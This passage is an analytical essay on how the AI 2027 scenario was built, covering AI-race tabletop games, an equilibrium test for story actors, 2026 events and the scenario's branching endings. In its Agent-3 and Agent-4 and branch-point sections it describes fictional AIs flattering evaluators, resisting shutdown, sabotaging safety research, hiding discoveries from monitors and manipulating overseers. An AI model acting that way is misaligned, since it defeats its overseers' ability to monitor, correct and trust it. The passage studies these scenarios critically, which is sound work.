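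The starting position differs slightly from the story's. In *AI 2027*, China has stolen only Agent-2, the model before the superhuman coder. A Chinese player who already has America's best model may see less reason to attack Taiwan or ask for a treaty than a Chinese leader who is falling behind. The Montréal session starts later, in January 2028, with an AI that codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts at a growing range of other tasks.

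According to the front page of *AI 2027*, approximately 25 games informed the scenario. The project's About page puts that number at "more than a dozen" and adds that hundreds of different people took part. It also gives a figure of "over 30" for all the games the project has run. The figure of 25 fits better with hundreds of participants, since 25 games have room for 200 to 350 players and 13 games for only 104 to 182.

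### What a game adds to writing

An author working alone decides what every character does and knows every secret. This makes it hard to write a president who trusts an AI that the author knows is lying. The author can also easily leave a rival government idle for six months because the plot needs it. In a tabletop exercise, someone else plays that government and wants it to do well. The American player also reacts during the game, whereas the 2021 vignette workshop relied on critics to point out that a government would react.

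A tabletop exercise can also make governments look too active, because the players spend the afternoon on AI and have nothing else to deal with. In *AI 2027*, AI is only fifth on the administration's list of priorities until OpenBrain demonstrates Agent-2's hacking skills. It then rises only to second, behind whatever crisis is happening at the time.

Players also make moves that nobody planned. One player's account of a recent game describes missile strikes that destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips. Taiwan then mattered even more, because each month's production was a larger share of what was left. If strikes destroy 90% of the stock, a month's production becomes ten times as large relative to the remainder. In the same game, a power struggle inside an American AI company made it important who physically controlled the computers and could write the AI's standing instructions.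 A writer working alone might think of either complication, but could easily miss both.

Repeated play also gives a rough idea of how often different events occur. Most of the project's games end with superintelligence, and all of them include cyberattacks. Governments sometimes fail to react and leave power to the leading company, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. Whether the AI does what people intend or is misaligned also varies between games.

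These are useful warnings to a writer whose draft has no cyberattacks, but they aren't measurements. The project reports results with words like "sometimes" and "a few" instead of counts. Some of the results also follow from the set-up. A game that starts with a theft of weights is likely to have more hacking, and if dice determine the AI's values, the share of games with a misaligned AI mostly reflects the odds the organisers set.

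### Did a game change the plot?

*AI 2027* doesn't attribute any particular event to a tabletop exercise, either in its story or in its notes. The notes do give sources for many other choices, such as the compute forecast for the number of Agent-3 copies and the takeoff forecast for the fourfold speedup in research. The introduction to *AI 2040* lists tabletop exercises among its sources, along with conversations with experts and experience at OpenAI, but doesn't connect any of them to a step in the plan.

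Several events in *AI 2027* resemble what players often do in the exercises. The president retaliates for the theft of Agent-2 with cyberattacks, both sides move forces around Taiwan, and the Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres. But people who follow AI policy were already discussing all of these possibilities, and the team designed the game around its own scenario, so the game could have influenced the scenario or the reverse.

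The project has been more explicit about what it gets from writing. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), which announced the work that became *AI 2040*, recommends testing a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it works, much as AI Impacts had in 2021. The exercises may well have influenced both stories as the team says, by informing its general sense of how AGI might go, but that kind of influence leaves no trace that a reader could check.

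A log of the games would help readers judge whether the players had good reasons for their moves. It could have recorded, for example, that China's player refused a treaty in most games and that the authors rewrote a chapter as a result. Readers would still have to check whether each actor in the finished story would want to change its move after seeing what the others were doing.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

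Intelligence Rising, which researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed from free-form role-play, has produced a longer and better documented series of games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most had 8 to 12 players, but five games at conferences had 20 to 60.

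Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among branches of AI. Teams make these choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power.

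Some patterns recurred across games. Teams stole one another's AI secrets, and companies told governments how important safety was while neglecting it themselves. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, on the last turn. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one party usually cheated. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan over chips, which slowed AI progress without stopping it.

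In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players worked on AI safety or were training to. This result matters to a writer planning something like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, but waiting looks worse than it is when a game is about to finish. Unlike a real company or government, a team that waits on the last turn has no time left to benefit from its caution.

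Several of the other patterns are partly built into the rules:

| Rule | Recurring result |
|---|---|
| New AI products cause problems that governments must deal with unless they act early | Governments react too late |
| An American attempt to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, such as opposition in Congress | Full nationalisation is easier in China |
| The US team faces an election every two turns | Elections distract the US team |

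The designers' rules, which may well be realistic, make companies outpace governments unless governments act early. When companies do outpace governments in the games, the result mostly confirms that players don't act early, which is a narrower finding than that real governments will be too slow.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about the study's limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper. They regularly compared notes, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in a form after only 17 of the 43 games and wrote reports for clients after about a quarter. For the findings, each facilitator listed answers to three questions, and the three then grouped the answers together. Claims about what happened "in most games" therefore rely partly on memory.

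The players also had similar backgrounds. Most heard about the games by word of mouth in circles interested in AI risk, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism conferences. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. This made their moves better informed, but it also meant that few had ever run a government or a large company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

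### RAND's four crisis meetings

RAND used a more controlled format and participants with more government experience. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, from the "Day After AGI" series. Of the 50 participants across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

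Each run lasted two hours. Participants played members of a committee that advises the American president on national security. On the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. On the second turn, set a week later, they learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

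The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to head off a move against Taiwan. They would want China's help against terrorists, and would need it urgently against a rogue AI. They couldn't both prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it, so they asked above all for a way to identify the attacker quickly. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

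This finding shows how a game can help a writer identify a fact on which a decision depends. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 bears the "unmistakable" signs of a government operation, and the president soon retaliates against DeepCent. RAND's participants would have had a much harder time if the evidence had been unclear, and a version of the story with an uncertain culprit might go quite differently.

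RAND's exercise can't show how the scenario would develop, because the second turn is the same whatever the players choose on the first. Smith and colleagues used the runs to list the questions, abilities and plans that officials would need in a crisis. They put off judging which policies were best until there had been enough runs to look for trends, and noted that they had made small changes to the scenario between runs. RAND has also varied the crisis. Another report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers a scenario called Two Moonshots.

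### Why thirty games are not thirty futures

The share of the AI Futures Project's games that end in a world war is an unreliable estimate of the chance of one. If "a few" means three out of 30, the estimate would be about 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27% even if the games were independent samples of the future. They aren't independent, because they share a starting position, a small group of facilitators, and players from the same professional circles. If one game is wrong about how generals behave, the others are probably wrong in the same way.

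A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the results of any two games have a correlation of *r*, then *n* games contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a made-up but modest figure, 30 games are worth about 4.4. Playing more of them hardly helps, because the number can never rise above 1/*r*, which here is five.

The formula covers only how much can be learned from the games about the world as the organisers have set it up. It doesn't correct a mistake that all the games share. If the facilitators overestimate how well sabotage works, sabotage will succeed too often however many games they run. Games that start with a superhuman coder in April 2027 also can't show how likely the world is to reach that position.

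Now that *AI 2027* has been published, players may arrive knowing how the story goes. The organisers of the Montréal session recommended it as background reading. If players then race China, trust the AI and lose control, they may be predicting what people would do or just repeating what they have read.

The players also can't be as clever as the characters they play. Adler pointed out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. The facilitator has to make up for this too, by deciding whether a plan that a human thought of in a few minutes would have worked for something much smarter. Another player wished the game could respond accurately to creative strategies instead of depending on the facilitator's quick judgments.

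A better way to learn from games is to replay them with one assumption changed. The player who described the missile strikes had played two versions. In one, much like *AI 2040*, a competent American government was very worried about AI and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. The player attributed this to China having less computing power and less influence abroad, which left it little to offer an America that refused to stop. But Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, and the second game started only about nine months before superintelligence. One game of each version can't show whether China lost because of its position, its player or the late start.

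## Writing the decisions of companies, governments and AI systems

Without players to make the decisions, an author usually gives each actor a goal, some knowledge and a few options, then picks the option that best serves that goal. That choice changes the situation for the other actors, and their responses become the next events.

In the February 2027 chapter of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government because the executive branch is almost the only actor that can still stop the company, and it would be displeased to find out some other way. The officials care most about hacking, since thousands of copies of Agent-2 can search for weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. The president therefore adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. But Chinese spies inside the company already know what Agent-2 can do, and China steals it before the requirements make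 any difference. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Each of these decisions is unsurprising, but they leave OpenBrain much more tightly under the control of a government it only wanted to stay on good terms with.

### OpenBrain

OpenBrain wants to beat China and its American competitors by automating research, so it keeps Agent-2 in-house. It cites the model's dangers, but it also wants to use the model for its own research. In July 2027, its American rivals release models nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its best model. The rivals also lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but by then the president is on OpenBrain's side.

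An author could have given the company other priorities. A company that cared more about revenue would have sold Agent-2 straight away, and the public would have learned much earlier how good the models were. A company with a more cautious board might have given up some of its lead to work on safety. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that if AI moves this fast, safety will depend on a few insiders: the leaders, the alignment team and any employees willing to protest. OpenBrain's employees do protest in the story, but to stop the White House from replacing their chief executive.

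A made-up company didn't single out a real one, and it let the story survive a change of leader in the real race.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* puts the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader replied that it no longer made sense to call any company the leader, because different companies were ahead in different areas. The size of the gap affects the plot, because a company with a nine-month lead can keep its best model to itself for a while and still sell the best product on the market, but a company with a one-month lead probably can't.

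The fictional company also has no history, and its chief executive has no name, no record of promises about safety and no past quarrels with the president. Because the story centres on one company, the government has only one important relationship to manage, whereas a real government can favour one developer and punish another.

### China and the United States

China's General Secretary distrusts software companies and would rather invest in factories. He changes course in mid-2026, when hawks in the Party persuade him that China is losing the race. China has far less computing power than America, so its best hope is to stop dividing that power among competing companies. He orders the companies to immediately share what they know, and over the following year their best researchers join DeepCent.

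He could instead have left the companies to compete, or concentrated on spreading AI through the factories he cares about. Party members in the story also discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, explains that a country that is behind might prefer openness because its companies gain by learning from one another and it has few discoveries that would help the leading country. Dean therefore expects China to put little effort into guarding its research ideas until the theft brings it close to the frontier, but to guard its data centres sooner, mainly for fear of American sabotage.

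The American government wants to win the AI race, though voters dislike the technology. It builds closer ties with OpenBrain in stages, and *Introducing AI 2027* compares the resulting relationship to the one between the government and a defence contractor. By August 2027 officials have a plan to seize the data centres of trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. They also consider an arms control treaty but would rather extend the American lead, and Chinese approaches to American diplomats fail.

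China's restraint at this point is harder to explain than America's refusal. Alexander compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons. A country that expects its rival to get them first has a strong incentive to act drastically beforehand. In August, AI speeds up research tenfold at DeepCent and 25-fold at OpenBrain, and new export controls will probably widen the gap. China's hawks urge action against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, but China doesn't act before the story splits. An author could easily have written a blockade here, and leaving it out is a prediction that needs as much justification as including it.

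### Agent-3 and Agent-4

AI 2027 gives each model a different main motive, drawing on its AI goals supplement. Agent-3's is to look good to the people who evaluate it. If researchers ask about the AI race, it gives a measured answer that mentions some theoretical concerns and concludes that current methods seem to be working. It isn't plotting anything, and it even tries, more or less, to make Agent-4 follow OpenBrain's written rules. It fails for much the same reasons as the humans did: it can't reliably tell success from failure, and nobody in charge wants to give up much performance for safety.

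In AI 2027, the AI system Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. AI 2027 compares it to a chief executive who complies with regulations while dreaming of their repeal. Individual copies of Agent-4 are switched off all the time and don't mind, but the collective does. AI 2027 therefore presents the collective as a single character, much as one might write about a company.

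In "AI 2027", Agent-4 stays in its data centre because an AI that OpenBrain trusts will get to design its own successor. In many older stories, the AI tries to escape. Agent-4 works hard at most of its tasks, but it sabotages the small part of safety research that might solve the alignment problem or expose Agent-4. It also sabotages any work on new capabilities that would lead OpenBrain to replace it.

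OpenBrain then catches Agent-4's sabotage. AI 2027 concedes that such an AI could very plausibly go undetected, and that an AI like Agent-3 might care about people at least to some extent. Either change would transform the plot. If Agent-4 hid its sabotage perfectly, there would be no memo to leak and no crisis for the committee to settle. The story therefore depends on an AI clever enough to scheme but not quite clever enough to avoid being caught. That could happen, but it is also very convenient for the plot. The story also assumes that the AIs stop reasoning in readable English in 2027. AI 2027 says that if they didn't, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

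### Is the world in equilibrium?

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the *AI 2027* authors several months after that scenario, describes a test for this kind of writing. At any point in a story, the writer asks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others have done and the constraints it faces. This is very similar to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where nobody can do better by changing only their own move. Actors in a story can miss opportunities, as real people do through ignorance or failure to coordinate, but the writer should state the reason. The authors think their tabletop exercise produces stories roughly in equilibrium because each player pursues the interests of one role.

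China's decision about when to steal OpenBrain's weights is a good one to try this on. In mid-2026 China's hackers think they can steal a model, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. China can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being locked out.

In the story, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, so a theft gives it about six months with a model it couldn't yet have built. A rough calculation can assume that the stolen model speeds up DeepCent's research as much as it does OpenBrain's, and that by early 2027 DeepCent's own models give it a speedup of 1.5.

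| Model stolen | Date | Research speed without the theft | Research speed with it | Extra progress in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Mid-2026 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 months |
| Agent-2 | February 2027 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 months |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 1.5 | 4 | 15 months |

Agent-2 is worth three times as much as Agent-1, so China is better off waiting to steal it unless the delay cuts the chance of success by more than two-thirds. That seems unlikely, because Dean expects OpenBrain's security in 2026 to improve only enough to stop criminal gangs. Waiting also gives China time to protect itself. By February it has 40% of its AI compute at the guarded Tianwan site, with outside connections closed, and America's retaliatory cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage.

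By the same reasoning, China should wait another month for Agent-3, unless the delay would cut the chance of success by more than 40%. The story does include a possible reason to act in February. The president has just ordered tighter security, and China's spies might well hear about it. China also can't be certain when Agent-3 will be ready. Russia does wait too long, and its attempt to steal Agent-2 fails.

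The calculation is crude, because DeepCent has less compute than OpenBrain and so would gain less from a stolen model, and because progress made in 2026 would also help its later work. But it shows that an author applying the test has to explain why China didn't act earlier or wait longer.

The author then has to check that OpenBrain's decisions make sense too. If OpenBrain can guess that China will try to steal the weights, it should already have protected them. Dean's explanation for 2025 is that companies gain more from giving many employees access to the weights than from restricting it. In 2026 they have more reason to improve security, because a lead in automated research compounds, but keeping out a determined government would take much more work and probably government help. This is plausible, but after the theft OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast outside connections,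 which slows its research only a little, and a critic could reasonably ask why it didn't do that in January.

A story can pass the test and still be unlikely. Suppose America and China would each stop developing AI if the other did, but would each rather race than stop alone. A story in which both race is in equilibrium, and so is one in which both stop. The test rules out a story in which only one country stops, but it doesn't show which of the other two will happen.

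### Ego and whim

One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post argued that the test fails for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and inconsistent export controls seemed to come from ego or whim. If Xi Jinping insulted Trump's record on AI on national television, the reader suggested, American policy would change enormously even though neither country's interests had changed.

Kokotajlo replied that he didn't think the world was in equilibrium and wanted the test as a sanity check. If a plan works only when a major actor behaves very differently from what its incentives suggest, that counts against the plan without necessarily ruining it. A plan could reasonably require an irrational president if its author gave an argument that the president would be irrational "in the required way".

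This answer works well for someone proposing a policy, who can look for one that works under many different presidents. It is less help to a forecaster, who has to say what one particular president will do. The president in *AI 2027* is a fairly ordinary politician who listens to advisers, worries about betrayal and postpones difficult decisions. Making him more erratic might have been more realistic, but any particular whim chosen for him would have been improbable.

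Another reader pointed out that scenarios make assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who can overrule them. In *AI 2027*, Congress issues subpoenas and many legislators want to stop AI, but the White House and OpenBrain make the decisions that matter. Someone who expects Congress or the courts to do more will reject much of the plot, even if every actor behaves rationally.

### China in 2026

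The 2025 chapters contain hardly any government decisions, so the comparison with real politics mostly concerns 2026. The boldest claim is that China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026.

Chinese leader Xi Jinping called AI an "epoch-making" technological transformation in January, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). Johnson (2025) had already described a Chinese system in which state institutions, elite laboratories and companies worked together towards AGI, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

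But China's AI companies didn't merge. Lin (2026) argues in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that market forces are driving the country's AI industry as much as the state is. Companies poach one another's researchers and fight price wars, and in May DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% price cut for its latest model. More than thirty provincial governments back their own favourites, often against Beijing's priorities. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. Peng (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that in October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, another Chinese technology company. Osawa describes in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* how three big companies from other parts of the tech industry are starting to build large models.

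Johnson and Lin could both be right, since a government can set common goals for companies that compete fiercely. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism". Outsiders might also miss the early stage of nationalisation in the story, when companies mainly exchange ideas. They would be more likely to notice the state taking over DeepSeek, and in October DeepSeek was looking for private money.

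Xi also spoke at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he attended in person for the first time. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, notes that many foreign observers were listening for a retreat from open models, but Xi repeated the usual line encouraging open source. He gave much more attention to using AI to upgrade industry. This fits the General Secretary's motive in the story surprisingly well, because a leader who prefers factories to software companies can put AI into the factories without gathering the researchers at a nuclear power plant. But Xi ended with unusually strong language about adapting to change and preventing "loss of control", so the policy may not last.

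The story was more accurate about China's shortage of computing power. In it, export controls leave DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls. That month the United States announced rules to stop overseas data centres from using advanced AI chips to serve companies headquartered in China. Lim (2026), in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, describes reports that DeepSeek was limiting its free users to save computing power.

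### Washington and the companies

In the story, the Department of Defense quietly gives OpenBrain more work in late 2026, and the main obstacle is bureaucracy. In reality, the Pentagon designated Anthropic, a leading American developer, a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The government refused any restrictions, and an appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026.

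*AI 2027* anticipated that the military would want these models and that officials would come to distrust the company making them. But in the story, officials don't start to worry that OpenBrain's aims may differ from the country's until October 2027. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the court's majority accepted a similar argument a year before that, finding that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The story didn't anticipate that a leading company would refuse the government's terms, which OpenBrain was never likely to do because it always wants to please the White House.

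The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no real counterpart in the story either. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes it in *What's In A Name?* as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In *AI 2027*, the government makes its demands privately, through its contract with one company. Voluntary commitments don't really contradict the AI Futures Project's view that major intervention was unlikely this early, though the Pentagon's action against Anthropic comes closer to doing so.

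The story also failed to predict who would ask for a slowdown. In the story, the requests come from companies that are losing and, later, from OpenBrain's own safety team. In September 2026, they came from the heads of leading companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

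A writer could have arrived at this by applying the equilibrium test. A company that slows down alone loses its place, but it loses much less under a rule that also binds all its competitors. OpenBrain has a comfortable lead, so it would give up more than its American rivals under such a rule. The real race is close, so no company has much of a lead to give up. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave a less generous explanation for the legislation Amodei proposed in November, calling it "regulatory capture".

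Competition with China makes it harder to pause AI development, both in the story and in reality. OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to pause because DeepCent, their Chinese rival, is two months behind. *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* (Jing, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Chinese companies were pressing ahead with open-source tools and large-scale deployment while American executives talked about slowing down.

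## Branch points and multiple endings

*AI 2027* splits into two endings when a committee has to decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4. Its team says they wrote forwards without aiming at any particular ending and arrived at the race ending, in which everyone dies. They then went back to the committee's decision and wrote the slowdown ending, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

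The second ending was harder to write and went through several versions. This time the authors started with the result they wanted, humans staying in control, and looked for the most likely route to it from a bad starting position. Kokotajlo had complained in 2021 about stories written backwards from their endings. This ending was written that way, but that is a sensible way to work out how a good outcome would probably come about.

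Lifland told Filan that the team wanted to learn which decisions separated success from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. In the published ending with a slowdown, two or three months are enough to solve alignment. The team spent a while trying to write a story that would still end well if alignment took much longer, but they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. This is some evidence that a long slowdown is unlikely, although other writers might have managed it. The same group still recommended a long slowdown in *AI 2040*.

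### The vote on Agent-4

By October 2027, Agent-4's safety research is suspiciously poor, and probes that monitor its internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The safety team has also deliberately built treacherous models and found that its methods can't reliably detect the treachery or train it away. These experiments show that OpenBrain could have a scheming AI without knowing it, but they don't show that it has one.

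The less worried researchers reply that probes give false alarms and that an AI doing safety research has to think about deception. They also argue that even if Agent-4 is treacherous, it can't do much harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it. This last argument is the weakest, since Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3 and runs the company's cybersecurity.

The Oversight Committee makes the decision. The White House creates this joint company and government committee after the leak by expanding its contract with OpenBrain. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a replacement that people can understand, even if it is less capable. America would then lose its two-month lead unless the government also sabotaged DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or reached a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise,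 in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

In *AI 2027* the committee votes six to four in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other, so two of the ten members vote differently. The slowdown ending attributes the result to public pressure and the committee's own fears, but both are also present before the vote in the race ending. Nothing in the story explains why the two members switch. This makes sense if the decision could easily have gone either way, but a reader who wants the committee to slow down doesn't learn whom to persuade, or how.

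### Consequences and luck

Because of the vote, OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, so half a million of them have to message one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much expertise. The researchers isolate copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks and question each one about its past research, and the copies contradict one another. It turns out that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the inside of a neural network, and had hidden this so that it could use the knowledge to pass its own goals to its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English.

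The vote also has a price. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold and Safer-1 manages only 20-fold, so DeepCent catches up.

Much of the rest is luck:

- Locking the memory works, although Agent-4 handles security and might have seen it coming.
- Agent-4's hidden discoveries are just simple enough for people to understand.
- Safer-1 is still misaligned, but by January the researchers have a training method that gives Safer-2 the right goals.
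- The heads of five rival American companies let OpenBrain have most of their computing power and don't sue.
- China considers going to war to force a mutual slowdown, and doesn't.
- Some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world, but none of them tries.

A committee could vote to slow down and get none of these six things. If each had a 70% chance, given the ones before it, all six would happen about 12% of the time. The real chances may be higher or lower, but a story that needs all six is much less likely than the vote that starts it.

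After the split, the two endings are more alike than their names suggest. In both, the American and Chinese AIs make a private deal, and both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1. Both describe the economy of 2028 in almost the same sentences, with AIs managing the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced. Someone living through that year would struggle to tell which ending they were in. The endings differ in whether the American AI has the goals its makers intended, which depends on the technical work at least as much as on the vote.

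### What makes a good branch point

A branch point is most useful when identifiable people make a real decision there, because readers can then see who might act differently. The options should be roughly equally likely, since few readers need to prepare for a very unlikely future. The decision should also greatly affect what happens afterwards, or there is little reason to write two endings.

The committee's vote does fairly well on the first criterion. Readers learn which institution decides, what its options are and what each side argues, but not the members' names or which two change sides.

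It is harder to say whether the odds are close to even. A vote as close as six to four can come from lopsided odds. Suppose each of ten members independently has a 60% chance of voting to continue. The most likely result is six to four for continuing, but the committee has a 63% chance of a majority for continuing, a 17% chance of a majority for slowing down, and a 20% chance of a tie. When Filan said that the team considered the race ending more likely, Lifland didn't dispute it.

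The consequences could hardly be larger, since everyone dies in one ending and people settle the solar system in the other. But comparing one story from each side exaggerates what the vote does, because the authors chose a bad outcome for one side and a good outcome for the other. There are really four combinations:

| The committee votes to | The American AI has the intended goals | The American AI has other goals |
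|---|---|---|
| Continue | No ending | Race ending |
| Slow down | Slowdown ending | No ending |

In April 2028 of the slowdown ending, the safety team has one chance to get Safer-4 right and knows that if it has failed, it will find out too late. A third ending, the one missing from the bottom row, could have shown humanity losing even though the committee made the sensible choice. It would have been especially useful because readers would have learned more about how much a slowdown of a few months helps.

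The other missing ending is roughly the one AI companies hope for. *AI 2027* says in a note that, judging by private conversations, most people at the leading companies don't expect to need a slowdown because they don't expect misaligned AIs. The story can't end this way because Agent-4 is already misaligned when the committee meets.

The team could have split the story later, in November 2027 of the race ending. China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans want their government to negotiate, but the president refuses because America is winning. This decision is clearer than the committee's, and one person is responsible for it. But by then OpenBrain has started using Agent-5, which is already manipulating the people who oversee it, so a good outcome is less likely.

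The AI Futures Project also describes a fork at the end of the slowdown story without choosing a side. The Oversight Committee controls the superintelligence and must eventually either give up that power or use it to end democracy. A member who objects could go to the press or to Congress, but members with crimes to hide would have good reason to keep it. This fork meets the criteria at least as well as the October vote does, and the AI Futures Project calls both futures plausible, but it discusses them only briefly, in a box.

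### Do two endings look equally likely?

AI 2027 asks readers to choose between two endings. The authors don't consider the endings equally likely or equally serious as forecasts, though offering them side by side makes them look that way. They present the slowdown ending as their best guess at how people might "muddle through", and concede that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They also say that neither ending is a recommendation and that they disagree with many of the choices in both, although they think the committee is right to slow down.

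*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, praises the forecast as a whole. But it calls the race ending the only realistic path of the two, and finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. "Miracles" seems too strong a word for rival companies agreeing to merge under pressure from the president, but is a fairer description of researchers finding a reliable alignment method in about three months, after years without one.

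A single ending would have had the opposite problem, because readers would have taken extinction as the forecast, with no sense of what might prevent it. The simplest remedy would have been to print a probability beside each ending. The website already shows estimates of computing power and AI abilities next to the story, so another number wouldn't have seemed strange. The authors would have had to agree on the probabilities or show how much their estimates differed.

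Both endings of *AI 2027* also assume that AI automates research in 2027, that China steals a model, that Agent-4 is misaligned and that OpenBrain notices. A reader who doubts any of these has no branch to choose. The two endings can therefore make it seem that the main uncertainty about AI is how one committee will vote, when forecasters disagree far more about the events that lead to the vote. The authors knew this and explored many other branches while writing, and *AI 2027* invites readers to write their own from wherever they think the story first goes wrong.

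### Other people's branches

David Abecassis, who contributed ideas and feedback early on, wrote an alternative branch, which the AI Futures Project links to from its website. The project's $2,500 prize for alternative scenarios allowed more divergence, because an entry could have its own beginning, as all three of the project's examples did. A prize like this can bring in disagreement about the early steps if people who disagree think the work is worthwhile, but a full scenario takes months to write, and $2,500 is little pay for that much work.

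The AI Futures Project published two later alternatives on its own blog. One of them, Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025), takes up a possibility that the slowdown ending raises and then drops. In that ending, a few executives could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them, but they fear betrayal and decide to wait. Kastner co-wrote the project's December 2025 forecasting model, so he is not an outside critic.

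Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* followed in January 2026. Veld keeps OpenBrain but makes the story closer to the real race by adding two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027. In the original, OpenBrain loses its lead to China if it stops for two months, but in Veld's version it would lose its lead to the two American companies first. A committee that controls only OpenBrain therefore can't slow America down.

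Veld also questions how easily OpenBrain gets rid of Agent-4 in the slowdown ending. One LessWrong reader of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* described the story as exploring two assumptions, that Agent-4 resists and that the American government acts competently. The first makes a good outcome harder and the second makes it easier. The story also has closer competitors, so it differs from the original in at least three ways, and readers can't tell how much each one matters. Readers could learn more easily from branches that changed one thing at a time, though these would be duller to read.

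### Ten endings from nine questions

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* deals with disagreement about the early steps by offering five stories, each with its own list of assumptions and two endings. A reader who thinks AI is about to stall can start with the Plateau scenario, and one who expects a few companies to dominate can start with Big AI.

The Centre for Future Generations developed its scenarios much more mechanically than by writing forwards. Its researchers listed 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept nine that were reasonably independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible sets of answers. The researchers threw out combinations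 that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into roughly ten groups, and asked outside experts what they had missed.

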